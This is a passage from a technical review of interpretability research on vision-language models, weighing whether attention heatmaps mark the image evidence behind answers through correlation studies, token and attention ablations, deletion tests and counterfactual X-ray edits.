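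*SEE* (2026) tests whether a model can locate an object separately from whether it can answer questions about it, without using attention. Qwen3.5-4B answered 41 questions about small objects incorrectly. When asked to locate the object instead, it drew a box that matched the true one reasonably well in 20 of the 41 cases. *SEE* interprets this to mean that a model can often locate evidence it cannot yet make out. This explanation fits the attention results at least as well as the idea that the model made out the evidence but didn't use it.

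Finding the right answer inside a model while it gives a wrong one would support the stronger claim. Mann and colleagues did something like this in a single case. They asked PaliGemma whether a dog was wearing a collar, which it was. The attention map was sharply focused on the dog, but the model answered no. They then used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state from an earlier layer into word scores as if it came from the last layer. The score for "Yes" rose until layer 10 and then fell sharply by layer 14 of 18.

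Perhaps the model detected the collar and later layers overrode it. But "Yes" could also have risen because it is the usual answer to such questions. A picture of the same dog without a collar would help to tell these two explanations apart.

It is also not entirely clear which answers Liu and colleagues counted as wrong. They describe an exact-match score and a word-overlap score. An answer that matches exactly also overlaps completely, so the average overlap score can't be lower than the exact-match score. Yet it often is in their results. One LLaVA model, for example, has an overlap score of 27.8 and an exact-match score of 48.4. They must have used a looser rule for exact matches than the one they describe. If their charts use a strict rule, some of the "wrong" answers may be right answers in different words, which would make it less surprising that the model attended to the evidence.

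### Right answers often come with a little more attention

Models can attend to the evidence and still answer wrongly, but they may attend to it more when they answer correctly. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) compared right and wrong answers from six models, including Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision, on two or more datasets. The share of attention on the evidence was higher for right answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.040 to 0.113, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in nine of them.

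The difference in attention between right and wrong answers is too small to reveal much about a single answer. In the newer Qwen3.5-4B, attention from four heads selected for how well they locate objects predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. This means that a randomly chosen right answer would have more attention on the evidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about two times in three. The estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.77, because only 29 of the 191 answers were wrong.

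*Mind's Eye* (2026) tested models on visual puzzles whose answer options are part of the image, and found a correlation of 0.34 between attention to the correct option and answering correctly. Among the quarter of puzzles with the most attention on the correct option, the models solved only 35.7%, compared with more than 80% for people. When a model chose a wrong option, it attended about equally to that option and the correct one, so a person could not tell from the attention map which of the two it had picked.

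This pattern does not appear for other questions. *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary* (2026) compared cases where a model correctly reported an object with cases where it missed one, using 300 examples for each of four models. Attention to the object did not provide a rule for correcting answers that worked across models and types of error.

When a model describes an object that isn't in the image, there is no right region for it to attend to. *HaloProbe* (2026) found that in the last ten layers, attention to the image was sometimes higher for words naming these invented objects than for words naming real ones. High total attention to the image therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is describing something in it.

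### Sharp maps and scattered maps

People also judge heatmaps by their shape, reading a single bright spot as confidence and scattered spots as confusion. Mann and colleagues tested this impression on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They also published a workshop version of the study, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026).

They measured sharpness by the entropy of the map. If $\tilde{m}_s$ is the share of the image attention on patch *s*, after averaging over heads and answer tokens, then the entropy is

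$$H_s = -\sum_{s} \tilde{m}_s \log \tilde{m}_s$$

Lower entropy means a sharper attention map. Entropy is 0 if all the attention is on one patch, 1.39 if the attention is spread evenly over four patches, and 6.36 if it is spread evenly over all 576 patches of LLaVA-1.5.

The fragmentation score is the number of separate bright spots in the top 30% of the attention, minus one, so a map with a single bright spot scores 0.

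They then correlated both measures with correctness on 3,090 questions: 1,000 about whether an object is present (from POPE), 90 open-ended ones, 1,000 about counting and 1,000 about spatial relations. The correlation was 0.001 for fragmentation and −0.012 for entropy. Both confidence intervals lie within 0.05 of zero, so any overall relationship must be very weak.

#### What pooling can hide

A correlation over such different questions can be near zero even if each type of question has a clear pattern. In one of Mann and colleagues' examples, LLaVA was asked how many baseball players were in a picture of three. Its map had three separate bright spots, which suits a counting question, though the model answered "Four" with a probability of 92%. For "Is there a chair?", one bright spot might be ideal. If fragmentation is a good sign for counting and a bad sign for finding one object, the two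 patterns could cancel out when the questions are pooled.

Mann and colleagues noticed this kind of conflict themselves. The map was sharply focused on the relevant object for about 15% of the 100 wrong answers they examined, and it was scattered for about 22% of right answers, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy.

Pooling can't be the full explanation, because sharpness and fragmentation also failed on POPE alone, where every question asks whether an object is present. Their AUROC there was between 0.501 and 0.505 in the three models.

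#### Sharp focus on what?

Neither measure depends on where the attention falls. A map focused on the chair and one focused on a blank wall can have the same entropy, so these results do not conflict with those of Liu and colleagues.

Attention sinks make this worse, since Mann and colleagues did not remove them. In LLaVA, the entropy dropped by about 2.5 at layer 2, stayed nearly the same for 28 layers and rose again at the end. Mann and colleagues call this "early locking" and propose that the model selects its visual features early and then stops refining them. But Kang and colleagues found that LLaVA's visual sinks also appear at layer 2. The drop may be attention collecting on a few sinks, in which case the entropy mostly measures how strong the sinks are.

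The headline correlations are also reported without naming a layer, although the measures exist for every layer. A well-chosen layer or set of heads could give better results. When Mann and colleagues selected heads by their direct effect on the output and combined several features, they explained up to 8% of the variation in correctness for PaliGemma (a correlation of about 0.28), but less than 1% for the other two models.

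### Attention compared with other signs of a wrong answer

Mann and colleagues next tested whether a trained classifier could find a pattern that simple measures miss. One classifier received 11 features of the attention maps and predicted whether an answer was correct with 52% to 55% accuracy, close to chance. Another received the complete head-averaged maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA, or 18,432 numbers per question. It reached an AUROC of 0.725 on POPE, so the maps contain some information about correctness, though probably in a form that nobody could recognize in a heatmap.

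Even 0.725 may understate how much information attention contains, because the maps were averaged over heads. Also, if the classifier trained on 60% of the 1,000 POPE questions, as the general setup implies, it had only 600 training examples, each with 18,432 inputs.

For comparison, they trained probes to predict from the hidden state whether an answer was correct. They also had each model answer every question ten times with some randomness, and measured self-consistency, the share of the ten answers that matched the most common one. For example, seven "yes" answers and three "no" answers would give a self-consistency of 0.7.

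| Signal (AUROC on POPE) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness and fragmentation | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Self-consistency | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

Self-consistency can be measured without access to the model's internals, but it takes ten times as much compute as a single answer. Its correlation with correctness was 0.43. When all ten answers agreed, they were right 90.8% of the time.

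The hidden-state scores are impressive, but they may not hold elsewhere. A hidden state reflects the answer the model is about to give, so if most of a model's mistakes are wrong "yes" answers, a probe can beat chance just by detecting that the model is about to say yes. This is unlikely to explain a score of 0.956, but a control could have ruled it out. On other benchmarks, the probe's advantage was smaller or absent. In the workshop version, LLaVA's probe scored 0.745 on general questions about photographs and 0.721 on questions about text in them. For PaliGemma, the probability of the answer predicted correctness better than the probe did on both types of question.

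Some of the numbers are also puzzling. A linear probe on LLaVA's last layer scored 0.620, lower than the attention classifier, yet Mann and colleagues recommend that layer for probing. The workshop version lists the same probe score for each model on POPE as on the 90 open-ended questions, to three decimals, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

Later work with other methods supports the general finding. *CLOSE* (2026) used hidden states to detect invented objects in the output of Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and other models. The signal was strongest about halfway through the layers, whereas Mann and colleagues found it near the end, possibly because the tasks differed. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, hidden states also improved on asking the model whether the object was there. Among objects for which the model gave similar replies, the replies alone separated real from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.50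 to 0.77, and adding hidden states raised this to 0.65 to 0.86.

#### A good predictor may have little effect on the answer

Hidden states can predict correctness without causing it, just as attention can be on the evidence without affecting the answer. Mann and colleagues tested for a causal effect by disabling the hidden-state entries their probe relied on most. In LLaVA, disabling the top five lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%, while disabling five random entries had no effect. The test had only 200 questions, so the drop is a net loss of four correct answers.

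In PaliGemma, disabling the top ten lowered the score by 0.7 points, and disabling about half of all entries in the layer lowered it by one point. Disabling 56% of the entries in one layer of Qwen2-VL did not lower its score at all, even though its probe had been the most accurate of the three.

They also used the logit lens to measure how far the correct word's score was above that of the best wrong word at each layer. This margin predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72. It cannot serve as a warning, though, because calculating it requires knowing the correct answer.

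### Masking the brightest patches

Mann and colleagues argue that attention is necessary for the answer even though its shape does not predict correctness. When they masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 points in PaliGemma.

Neither version of the paper reports results for masking 30% of the patches at random. Hiding that much of a picture could easily lower the score by several points whichever patches are hidden, as Lotfinia and colleagues' control masks on X-rays suggest. Mann and colleagues did use random controls when they disabled parts of the hidden state, which makes the omission here more noticeable.

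With such a control, the experiment could show that the brightest patches matter more than others. It still wouldn't show that attention makes them matter, because masking a patch removes its content along with the attention it receives. Without it, the drop shows only that these two models use the image to some extent. That is compatible with a correlation near zero, since a model can depend on the bright patches whether or not it reads them correctly.

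The models are also small and fairly old, with LLaVA-1.5 dating from 2023 and the other two from 2024. Mann and colleagues note that attention and correctness might be more closely linked in larger models. The result for Qwen3.5-4B, a more recent model, is modest and gives little sign of a much closer link, but that model is also small.

### Attention between image tokens

Xi and colleagues report that attention involved the object in question much more often when the answer was right. They measured how image tokens attend to one another, whereas the other studies mostly measured how text tokens attend to the image. For each layer, they averaged the attention weights over heads and linked two patches if either gave the other a weight of at least 0.1. They then calculated the share of links with at least one end on the object. In a sample of 100 right and 100 wrong answers on POPE, this share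 averaged 13.1% for right answers and 4.2% for wrong ones.

They interpret this as misallocation, meaning that the model fails to attend to the evidence needed to answer the question. But in their setup the image comes before the question, so the image tokens have no information about the question. The links between patches would be exactly the same whether someone asked about the dog or the lamp in a photograph. The share can show how prominent an object is in the model's processing of the image, but not whether the model attended to it in response to the question.

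Object size could produce the whole difference. If links connected patches at random, an object covering a fraction *p* of the image would touch $1-(1-p)^2$ of them. An object that covers 2% of the image would touch 4% of the links, and one that covers 7% would touch 13.5%. Larger objects are also easier to recognize, so right answers about them should be more common. Xi and colleagues do not adjust for size.

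Another possible cause is that POPE also asks about objects that aren't in the picture, for which there is no region to measure. Xi and colleagues do not explain how they treated these questions. If they counted them as zero, and the model made mistakes more often on them than on others, that alone would lower the average for wrong answers. Sinks could also affect the share, because a patch that attracts attention from many others adds many links, wherever it is.

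Attention to the right region could still affect whether the answer is right. Image tokens exchange information before the question's tokens draw on them, so an object whose patches exchange little information may be poorly represented. But in the same paper, replacing some attention weights with noise left average accuracy about the same or better, which makes it harder to argue that errors come from attention to the wrong patches.

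### How the findings fit together

Suppose a model gives each patch of the evidence five times the average patch's attention when it answers correctly, and four times when it answers incorrectly. Liu and colleagues would find attention on the evidence in both cases, because they compare patches within an image. *Look at Where You Think* would find a small advantage for right answers. Mann and colleagues would find no correlation if the maps were equally sharp, because their measures ignore location. Xi and colleagues count links that form among the image tokens before the model has processed the question, so those links could differ widely between the two cases.

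Differences in question difficulty complicate all of these comparisons. A small or partly hidden object may attract less attention and also be harder to identify, so attention and correctness would go together even if neither affected the other. Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question avoids this problem. *Look at Where You Think* did so for 110 questions, using pairs of written-out chains of reasoning, one leading to the right answer and the other to a wrong answer. The share of attention on the evidence fell from 0.71 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.59 at the answer, and fell in the same way whether the answer was right or wrong.

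## Experiments that remove image tokens or change attention

Attention to the evidence may play no part in producing right answers, even if the two tend to occur together. To find out, researchers have to change something and see how the model's output changes. Removing or disabling one thing in this way is called an ablation. Researchers can remove part of the image to test whether the answer depends on that part's content, or keep the image and change only the attention weights to test whether the answer depends on how the model distributes its attention.

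### The deletion test

A deletion test scores a heatmap by removing patches in order of brightness, a few at a time. After each step, the researchers record the probability the model gives to its original answer. If the map marks the causal evidence, this probability should fall quickly. Suppose someone asks whether there is a dog in a photograph, and the model answers yes with a probability of 0.90:

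| Patches removed | Brightest first | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| All | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The usual score is the area under the curve, and lower is better. Averaging each pair of neighboring values and then averaging the four results gives 0.375 for the map and 0.60 for the random order. The test needs this random control, which Mann and colleagues' masking experiment lacked, because hiding any quarter of a picture usually makes a model less certain.

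In the last row, the model gives "yes" a probability of only 0.20 once the image is gone. This drop is large enough that a good map can clearly beat the random order. If the probability without the image were 0.85, even a perfect map could hardly beat the random order, and it would look useless because the question didn't need the image.

An insertion test instead starts from a fully blurred image and restores the patches that are brightest on the heatmap first. If the heatmap is good, the probability should rise quickly. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports both tests for an image classifier. On 200 images, heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, did clearly better than a random order in both tests.

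The two tests can disagree when evidence is redundant. If the photograph shows two dogs and the map highlights only one, deleting that dog may leave the probability at 0.89. Restoring the same dog to a blurred image may bring the probability back to 0.89. The map then scores badly on deletion and well on insertion, because the highlighted dog is sufficient for the answer but not necessary.

Yuan and colleagues adapted the deletion and insertion tests to vision-language models that write out their reasoning. They blur the chosen patches in the picture and rerun the vision encoder after every step. This matters because removing a token after the encoder can leave some of its information in other tokens. They also keep the model's written reasoning fixed and measure how likely the model still is to produce it. But a word late in the reasoning may stay likely because the earlier text already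 mentions the evidence, even if the model needed the image to write that text.

A map that passes a deletion test marks content that matters more to the answer than random content does, but it may not show how the model found that content. An outline of the dog drawn by hand, without running the model, would probably pass too. The random control is also slightly too easy to beat, because the map's bright patches tend to lie together on one object, while random patches are scattered and leave part of every object visible. A connected block of the same size elsewhere in the picture would be a fairer comparison.

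### Dropping most of the image tokens

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, deleted image tokens at random just before they entered the language model. With 75% of the tokens gone, LLaVA-1.5-7B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost only about 3% in accuracy on POPE's questions about whether an object is present. Two larger models did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens removed than with all of them. (One formula in the paper defines the ratio as the share of tokens kept, but the text and the falling accuracy fit the share removed.)

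Without any image, the seven models that Lan and colleagues tested scored between 50% and 57% on POPE, where guessing gives 50%. So they need the image, but a random quarter of its tokens is usually enough. If an object covers 20 patches, the chance that removing three quarters of the tokens at random removes all 20 is about $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. Lan and colleagues also point out that any remaining token may contain information about its neighbors.

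Blacking out 75% of the picture before it entered the vision encoder did much more damage, lowering accuracy on POPE by 14 to 19 points. Lan and colleagues consider this a small loss for such severe corruption, but LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 18 of the 44 points it had scored above chance. The gap between this loss and the 3% suggests that a good deal of information survives when researchers remove tokens after the encoder.

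Because of this redundancy, a model might keep its answer after losing the quarter of image tokens that are brightest in its attention map, even if the map correctly marked what the model was using.

### Removing the object's own tokens

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, chose the tokens by location instead. They used photographs in which the object in question covered about 2% to 4% of the area. They replaced its tokens with the average image token from 50,000 other pictures and asked whether the object was there. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong:

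| Tokens replaced (average number) | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-Phi |
|---|---|---|
| The object's own (13) | 15% | 28% |
| The object's own and their immediate neighbors (33) | 51% | 86% |
| Highest-ranked by a gradient method (40) | 36% | 27% |
| Random (40) | 0% | 0% |
| Random (250) | 0% | 2% |

The information about an object is evidently concentrated in and around its own patches. Including the neighboring patches tripled the effect, which is consistent with the encoder spreading information to nearby tokens. The gradient method selected more tokens but did less damage, so for these questions the object's location was a better guide than the gradient score to which tokens the answers depended on. Neo and colleagues also replaced the encoder sinks, the few tokens with unusually large norms, and none of LLaVA-1.5's yes-or-no answers changed.

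The figures for LLaVA-1.5 are less certain than they look. They are all multiples of 1/39, so they probably come from about 40 of the 4,318 photographs in the full set. The figures for LLaVA-Phi are consistent with a sample of 488 photographs.

Later studies support the general result. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three models and found that removing an object's tokens hurt performance significantly more than removing the same number at random. Without the object's tokens, the models located the object less than 10% of the time but still named it correctly in 20% to 30% of cases. *CircuitProbe* (2025) replaced 573 object tokens in a video model, which then lost 92.6% of its accuracy on open-ended questions. It lost only 10.7% when 900 random tokens were replaced.

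#### Saying yes when the object is gone

Lan and colleagues got a very different result when they took POPE questions whose correct answer was yes and blacked out exactly the object's pixels. LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered yes to 87% of the questions, down from 97%, and Qwen3-VL-8B to 94%, down from 99%.

Much of the disagreement comes from how Neo and colleagues selected their photographs. They kept only those in which the model stopped recognizing the object when noise covered it, which excludes every case where the model would have said yes even with the object covered. Their experiment shows where the information is when the model's answer depends on it, but Lan and colleagues show that the answer often doesn't depend on it.

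A blacked-out baseball glove may still look like a glove because its outline remains. When Lan and colleagues hid the outline too by blacking out the whole rectangle around the object, the share of yes answers fell to 71% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 44% for Qwen3-VL-4B. The remaining yes answers presumably come from the rest of the scene, since a baseball field suggests a glove, and from any general tendency the models have to say yes. For those answers, a heatmap that highlights the glove would look plausible but would not mark anything the answer depended on.

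Counting changed answers can also miss real effects, so Lan and colleagues measured the margin between the two answers, $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.98 to 0.70, the margin falls from 3.9 to 0.8, but the answer stays the same. Removing the object reduced the margins, so the object had contributed to many answers that did not change. The margins still stayed well above those measured with no image.

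### Blocking attention between image and text

Attention blocking, also called attention knockout, leaves the image tokens in place but stops certain other tokens from attending to them. Researchers set the chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding attention weights zero and increases the remaining weights so that they still sum to 1. This tests whether the model relies on the blocked attention connections rather than whether it relies on the content of the image.

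*What's in the Image?* used blocking to find out which layers matter in InternVL2-76B. A language model compared the objects InternVL2 described in 80 photographs when blocked with those it described when unblocked. The agreement score runs from 0 to 1, but an unblocked description reached only about 0.8 because the comparison was imperfect. When InternVL2 could use image tokens only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of all layers, it still scored between 0.75 and 0.81. Blocking from layer 40 onward made hardly any difference.

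Attention from the generated words to the image was strongest in roughly the first five layers, which the model turned out not to need. A heatmap from those layers would show where attention was strongest, but little about what the description depended on.

*What's in the Image?* also tested whether the most-attended tokens are sufficient. After the model described a picture once, the researchers kept only the query's tokens and the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention in each layer. The model then answered yes-or-no questions about the picture with 81.5% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the full image and 61.0% for the query's tokens alone. The most-attended tokens therefore contain useful information, but without results for a random 5%, we can't tell whether selecting tokens by attention helped. The results for random dropping on POPE suggest that a random 5% might do better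 than expected.

#### Removing content compared with blocking a route

Neo and colleagues ran both kinds of ablation on LLaVA-1.5, using questions such as "What is on the bed?" Replacing the tokens of the object and its neighbors made 87% of the right answers wrong. Keeping those tokens but blocking the last text token from attending to them in every layer reduced performance by only 33%. The model therefore depended on the object's information much more than on that particular route. Blocking had its largest effect in layers 15 to 24, where it reduced performance by 18%, and almost no effect in layers 1 to 10.

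Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, looked for the route in videos. They gave two 7-billion-parameter models a video and two descriptions in Italian, one correct and one with a small error, and checked which description the model found more probable. They then blocked attention to the video from different parts of the text, in all layers at once. For Qwen2.5-VL, the results were:

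| Text that could not attend to the video | Spatial: answers changed | Spatial: accuracy (points) | Causal: answers changed | Causal: accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 8.2% | +0.1 | 4.7% | −0.8 |
| Description A | 17.6% | −5.0 | 14.6% | −7.9 |
| Description B | 15.0% | −2.6 | 10.9% | −4.9 |
| Whole prompt | 26.4% | −11.8 | 21.6% | −15.5 |
| Response | 8.4% | −0.4 | 4.4% | +0.3 |

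Qwen2.5-VL scored 67% on spatial descriptions and 81% on causal ones with the video, compared with 54% and 62% without it. Blocking the whole prompt from attending to the video therefore removed more than four fifths of this gain, while blocking the response from attending to it removed almost none. The model had already taken in the evidence from the video while reading the descriptions. Nouns in the descriptions were consistently among the words that depended most on the video.

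#### The need for attention changes during an answer

*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of blocking attention to the image depends on how the model answers. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was asked to count objects of a certain color. Blocking attention from the answer's tokens to the image did not lower accuracy when the model answered immediately, provided the question's tokens had attended to the image, but it did when the model reasoned step by step. That loss was about two thirds as large if blocking began after 32 tokens, and small if it began after 64.

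The reason seems to be that the model writes the information it needs into its answer. When Osaka and colleagues supplied a text that listed every object with its color, blocking no longer reduced accuracy. A list without the colors did not help in the same way. An attention map averaged over a whole answer therefore mixes words that required the image with later words for which the model could use its own text.

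Osaka and colleagues caution that a loss of zero does not necessarily mean the blocked route has no effect. Some answers may improve while others get worse, and other routes may compensate for the blocked one, as in the experiments in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*.

### Replacing attention weights with noise

Xi and colleagues replaced learned attention scores with three substitutes that don't depend on the question: random numbers, the vision encoder's attention weights, and a simple measure of how much the brightness varies within each patch.

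They replaced the weights in only some heads and layers. They ranked the heads in each layer by how much of their attention went to tokens outside the image and, for the main results, chose a band from the middle of the ranking. This band contained 30% of the heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and 60% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used layers 1 to 27 in the Qwen models, 18 to 23 in LLaVA-1.5 and 21 to 27 in LLaVA-OneVision.

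With noise in these heads, they tested four models on seven benchmarks: POPE, RealWorldQA, 3DSRBench, MMMU, VMC-Bench, HallusionBench and MathVista. Scores rose in 24 of the 28 combinations, and the largest loss was about half a point. The results looked different when they replaced every head in the same layers, as these scores on VMC-Bench show:

| Model | Learned weights | Noise in the middle band | Noise in all heads |
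|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.3 | 74.8 | 71.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.7 | 50.7 | 47.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 66.8 | 67.8 | 30.1 |

The choice of layers matters just as much. In LLaVA-1.5, noise in layers 2 to 7 lowered the score from 48.7 to 36.3, while noise in layers 12 to 17 lowered it by less than two points. Liu and colleagues found that attention in layers 14 to 19 was best at marking the evidence, so the model apparently loses little when many of the heads in some of those layers stop marking it.

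Xi and colleagues conclude that much of the attention on images is redundant. Their results support this for certain heads and layers, but not for attention in general. The small improvements in score are less convincing than the finding that scores did not fall. They chose the heads and layers by their scores on VMC-Bench, which contains questions from RealWorldQA, MMMU and MathVista, so four of the seven benchmarks, including VMC-Bench itself, overlap with the data used to choose them. Their baseline score for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE was also only 74.4, whereas Kang and colleagues reported 84.8 for the same model. The two groups may have scored it differently, but a gain of 0.6 points means little when the baselines differ by about ten.

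It is also unclear how far the experiment applies to typical heatmaps, which show attention from text tokens to image tokens. One of the three substitutes, the encoder's weights, describes attention between image patches, and Xi and colleagues do not explain how those weights would apply to text tokens. If the experiment replaced only the attention among image tokens, it left the weights behind a typical heatmap unchanged.

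Stable accuracy can also hide many changed answers. When Testa and colleagues blocked the instruction's attention to the video, 131 of Qwen2.5-VL's 1,600 spatial answers changed. Of these, 66 became right and 65 became wrong, so accuracy barely changed. Xi and colleagues report accuracy but not the number of changed answers, which would be more useful than accuracy to someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer.

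### Disabling the heads that attend to the image

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, disabled whole heads in PaliGemma-3B, starting with those that paid the most attention to the image. Another model, Gemma-3-12B, judged whether the captions and the answers to questions were accurate:

| Heads disabled | Accurate captions | Accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 68% |
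| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

The paper reports that with 50 heads disabled, the captions relied heavily on generic associations from language, and the answers were often plausible but wrong about the image.

They take the results as causal evidence that these heads support accurate output. That is reasonable for captions once 20 heads are disabled. The experiments used 100 to 200 images unless otherwise stated, so a drop from 83% to 81% is only two to four captions and could easily be chance. Answers to questions did not get worse with up to 20 heads disabled. Disabling 20 random heads would be a useful comparison, because losing any 20 heads may harm the captions.

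The difference between captions and answers may come from the tasks. A caption has to mention several things in the picture, while a model can often guess the answer to a question. If so, the same heads could matter a lot for one use of the model and hardly at all for another.

Disabling a head may also leave the answer unchanged because other heads make up for it. Suppose three heads each add 2 to the score for "yes", and the model says yes whenever the total is above 1. Disabling one or two of them doesn't change the answer, although all three contribute. Muhumuza and Kalenzi suspected such redundancy in their X-ray classifier. Shanbhag and colleagues disabled heads in progressively larger groups, which can reveal redundancy but makes it harder to tell which head mattered as the groups grow.

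### When the ablation itself confuses the model

An ablation can change the output by giving the model an input or internal state unlike anything in its training. Neo and colleagues used an average token to avoid this, because it resembles an ordinary image token more than a blank one does. The match is imperfect because the average of many vectors is usually shorter than a typical vector.

Lan and colleagues' experiments show that the way a picture is damaged can greatly affect a model's answers. They gave the models "unknown" as a third option on POPE. With heavy noise over the whole picture, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of questions and Gemma-3-12B for 78%. With three quarters of the picture black, the figures were 5% and 9%, and with no picture both were zero. If the models had responded only to how much evidence was missing, they should have chosen "unknown" most often when there was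 no picture.

Blocking attention can do similar damage. Testa and colleagues also used descriptions that differed in the order of events. LLaVA-OneVision scored 44% on these with the video and 38% without it. Its score fell to about 33% when the researchers blocked the whole prompt from attending to the video. Losing the video alone should have lowered the score only to about 38%, so the blocking itself probably caused some of the drop.

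A random control helps only if the random ablation is equally disruptive, which was in doubt when Kang and colleagues masked sinks.

### A useless map or an unneeded image?

When removing the bright patches changes nothing, the map may be wrong, but the question may also not have required the image, or the same evidence may be available elsewhere. To tell these apart, researchers can first remove the whole image and then compare the bright patches with random ones:

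| Removing the whole image | Removing bright or random patches | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Little effect | Little effect from either | The answer did not need the image, so the test cannot judge the map |
| Large effect | Bright patches matter more | The map marks some of the causal evidence |
| Large effect | Little effect from either | The evidence is redundant, or it has spread to other tokens |
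| Large effect | Similar, large effects from both | The map is uninformative, or damage from the ablation hides the difference |
| Large effect | Random patches matter more | The map misses important evidence |

LLaVA-Med-7B belongs in the first row. It answered yes whatever the chest X-ray showed, so no heatmap could have passed a deletion test on its answers. Random token dropping on POPE fits the third row, where an insertion test could show which patches are sufficient.

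Researchers should apply the check to single questions where they can, because a benchmark may mix questions that need the image with questions that don't. They also need to score answers the way people will use them. In Testa and colleagues' test on the order of events, Qwen2.5-VL was right 77% of the time when it had to reply with A or B, but only 43% of the time when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full sentences. Much of the difference came from wording. For pairs with the word "while", the model preferred the correct sentence 13% of the time with the video and 12% without it. The blocking experiments used the sentence probabilities, so a small effect in them doesn't show that the video matters as little when the model replies with a letter.

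## Experiments that locate the evidence without using attention

In a deletion test, researchers start with a heatmap and check whether its bright patches affect the model's answer. They can also intervene first to find which part of the image the answer depended on, then check whether a heatmap marks that part.

### Editing the finding out of an X-ray

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, did this for chest X-rays. They took findings that experts had marked with boxes in three public collections (ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR) and turned each into a question of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" They put the 6,170 questions to six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters: two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, and two versions of MedGemma. For each model, they kept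 only the questions that passed three filters:

1. The model answered correctly.
2. The answer flipped when RadEdit, an image-editing model for X-rays, repainted the marked boxes without the finding.
3. The answer stayed the same when RadEdit repainted everything outside the boxes, once with the instruction "No [finding]" and once with "No abnormality".

The second filter uses a counterfactual edit. RadEdit fills the boxes with plausible tissue instead of masking them in black, so the image still looks like an X-ray. The third filter guards against models that change their answer after any repainting, which is a risk because image editors can leave traces of their own. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a control that gives the editor Qwen-Image-Edit a picture without requesting a change, then maps where the output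 differs from the original.

The resulting benchmark, MedGround-Bench, has 3,940 samples, each pairing a question with a model whose answer passed the filters. The model answered directly in 1,880 samples and reasoned step by step first in the other 2,060. In both modes, only about a tenth of the correct answers passed.

This share is low partly because every question asks about a finding that is present. The correct answer is always yes, so a model that tends to say yes gets many right without using the finding. When Gemma3-4B reasoned step by step, it answered 92% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but fewer than 5% of the questions passed all three filters. MedGemma-4B, which has medical training, answered only 52% correctly, but nearly 18% passed.

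Failing a filter doesn't prove that the model didn't use the finding. RadEdit may have left traces of it, or the model may have used other evidence for the same answer. A model that identifies an enlarged heart by comparing the heart's width with the chest's also needs the area outside the box, so repainting that area could change its answer.

### How closely 11 methods matched the evidence

Xiong and colleagues then tested 11 attribution methods, procedures for marking the parts of an input that mattered to an output. They compared the marked area with the experts' boxes using intersection over union (IoU), the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers.

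Suppose the evidence region covers 100 squares of the image, a map marks 50 squares, and 25 squares are in both. The union is 125 squares, so the IoU is 25/125, or 20%. Precision is the share of the marked area that lies in the region, here 50%. Recall is the share of the region that the map covers, here 25%.

These are the scores for direct answers, in percent:

| Method | IoU, ImaGenome | IoU, VinDr-CXR | IoU, PadChest-GR | Precision, ImaGenome | Recall, ImaGenome |
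|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attention head | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 | 48.2 | 19.1 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 12.7 | 3.3 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 5.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 22.6 | 6.8 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 | 39.3 | 99.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 | 44.8 | 80.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.5 | 7.4 | 18.3 | 44.4 | 65.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 | 46.4 | 13.5 |
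| Asking the model for boxes | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 15.2 | 17.7 |
| Asking for names of regions, then outlining them | 37.6 | 8.3 | 21.8 | 46.6 | 74.6 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 | 60.3 | 36.7 |
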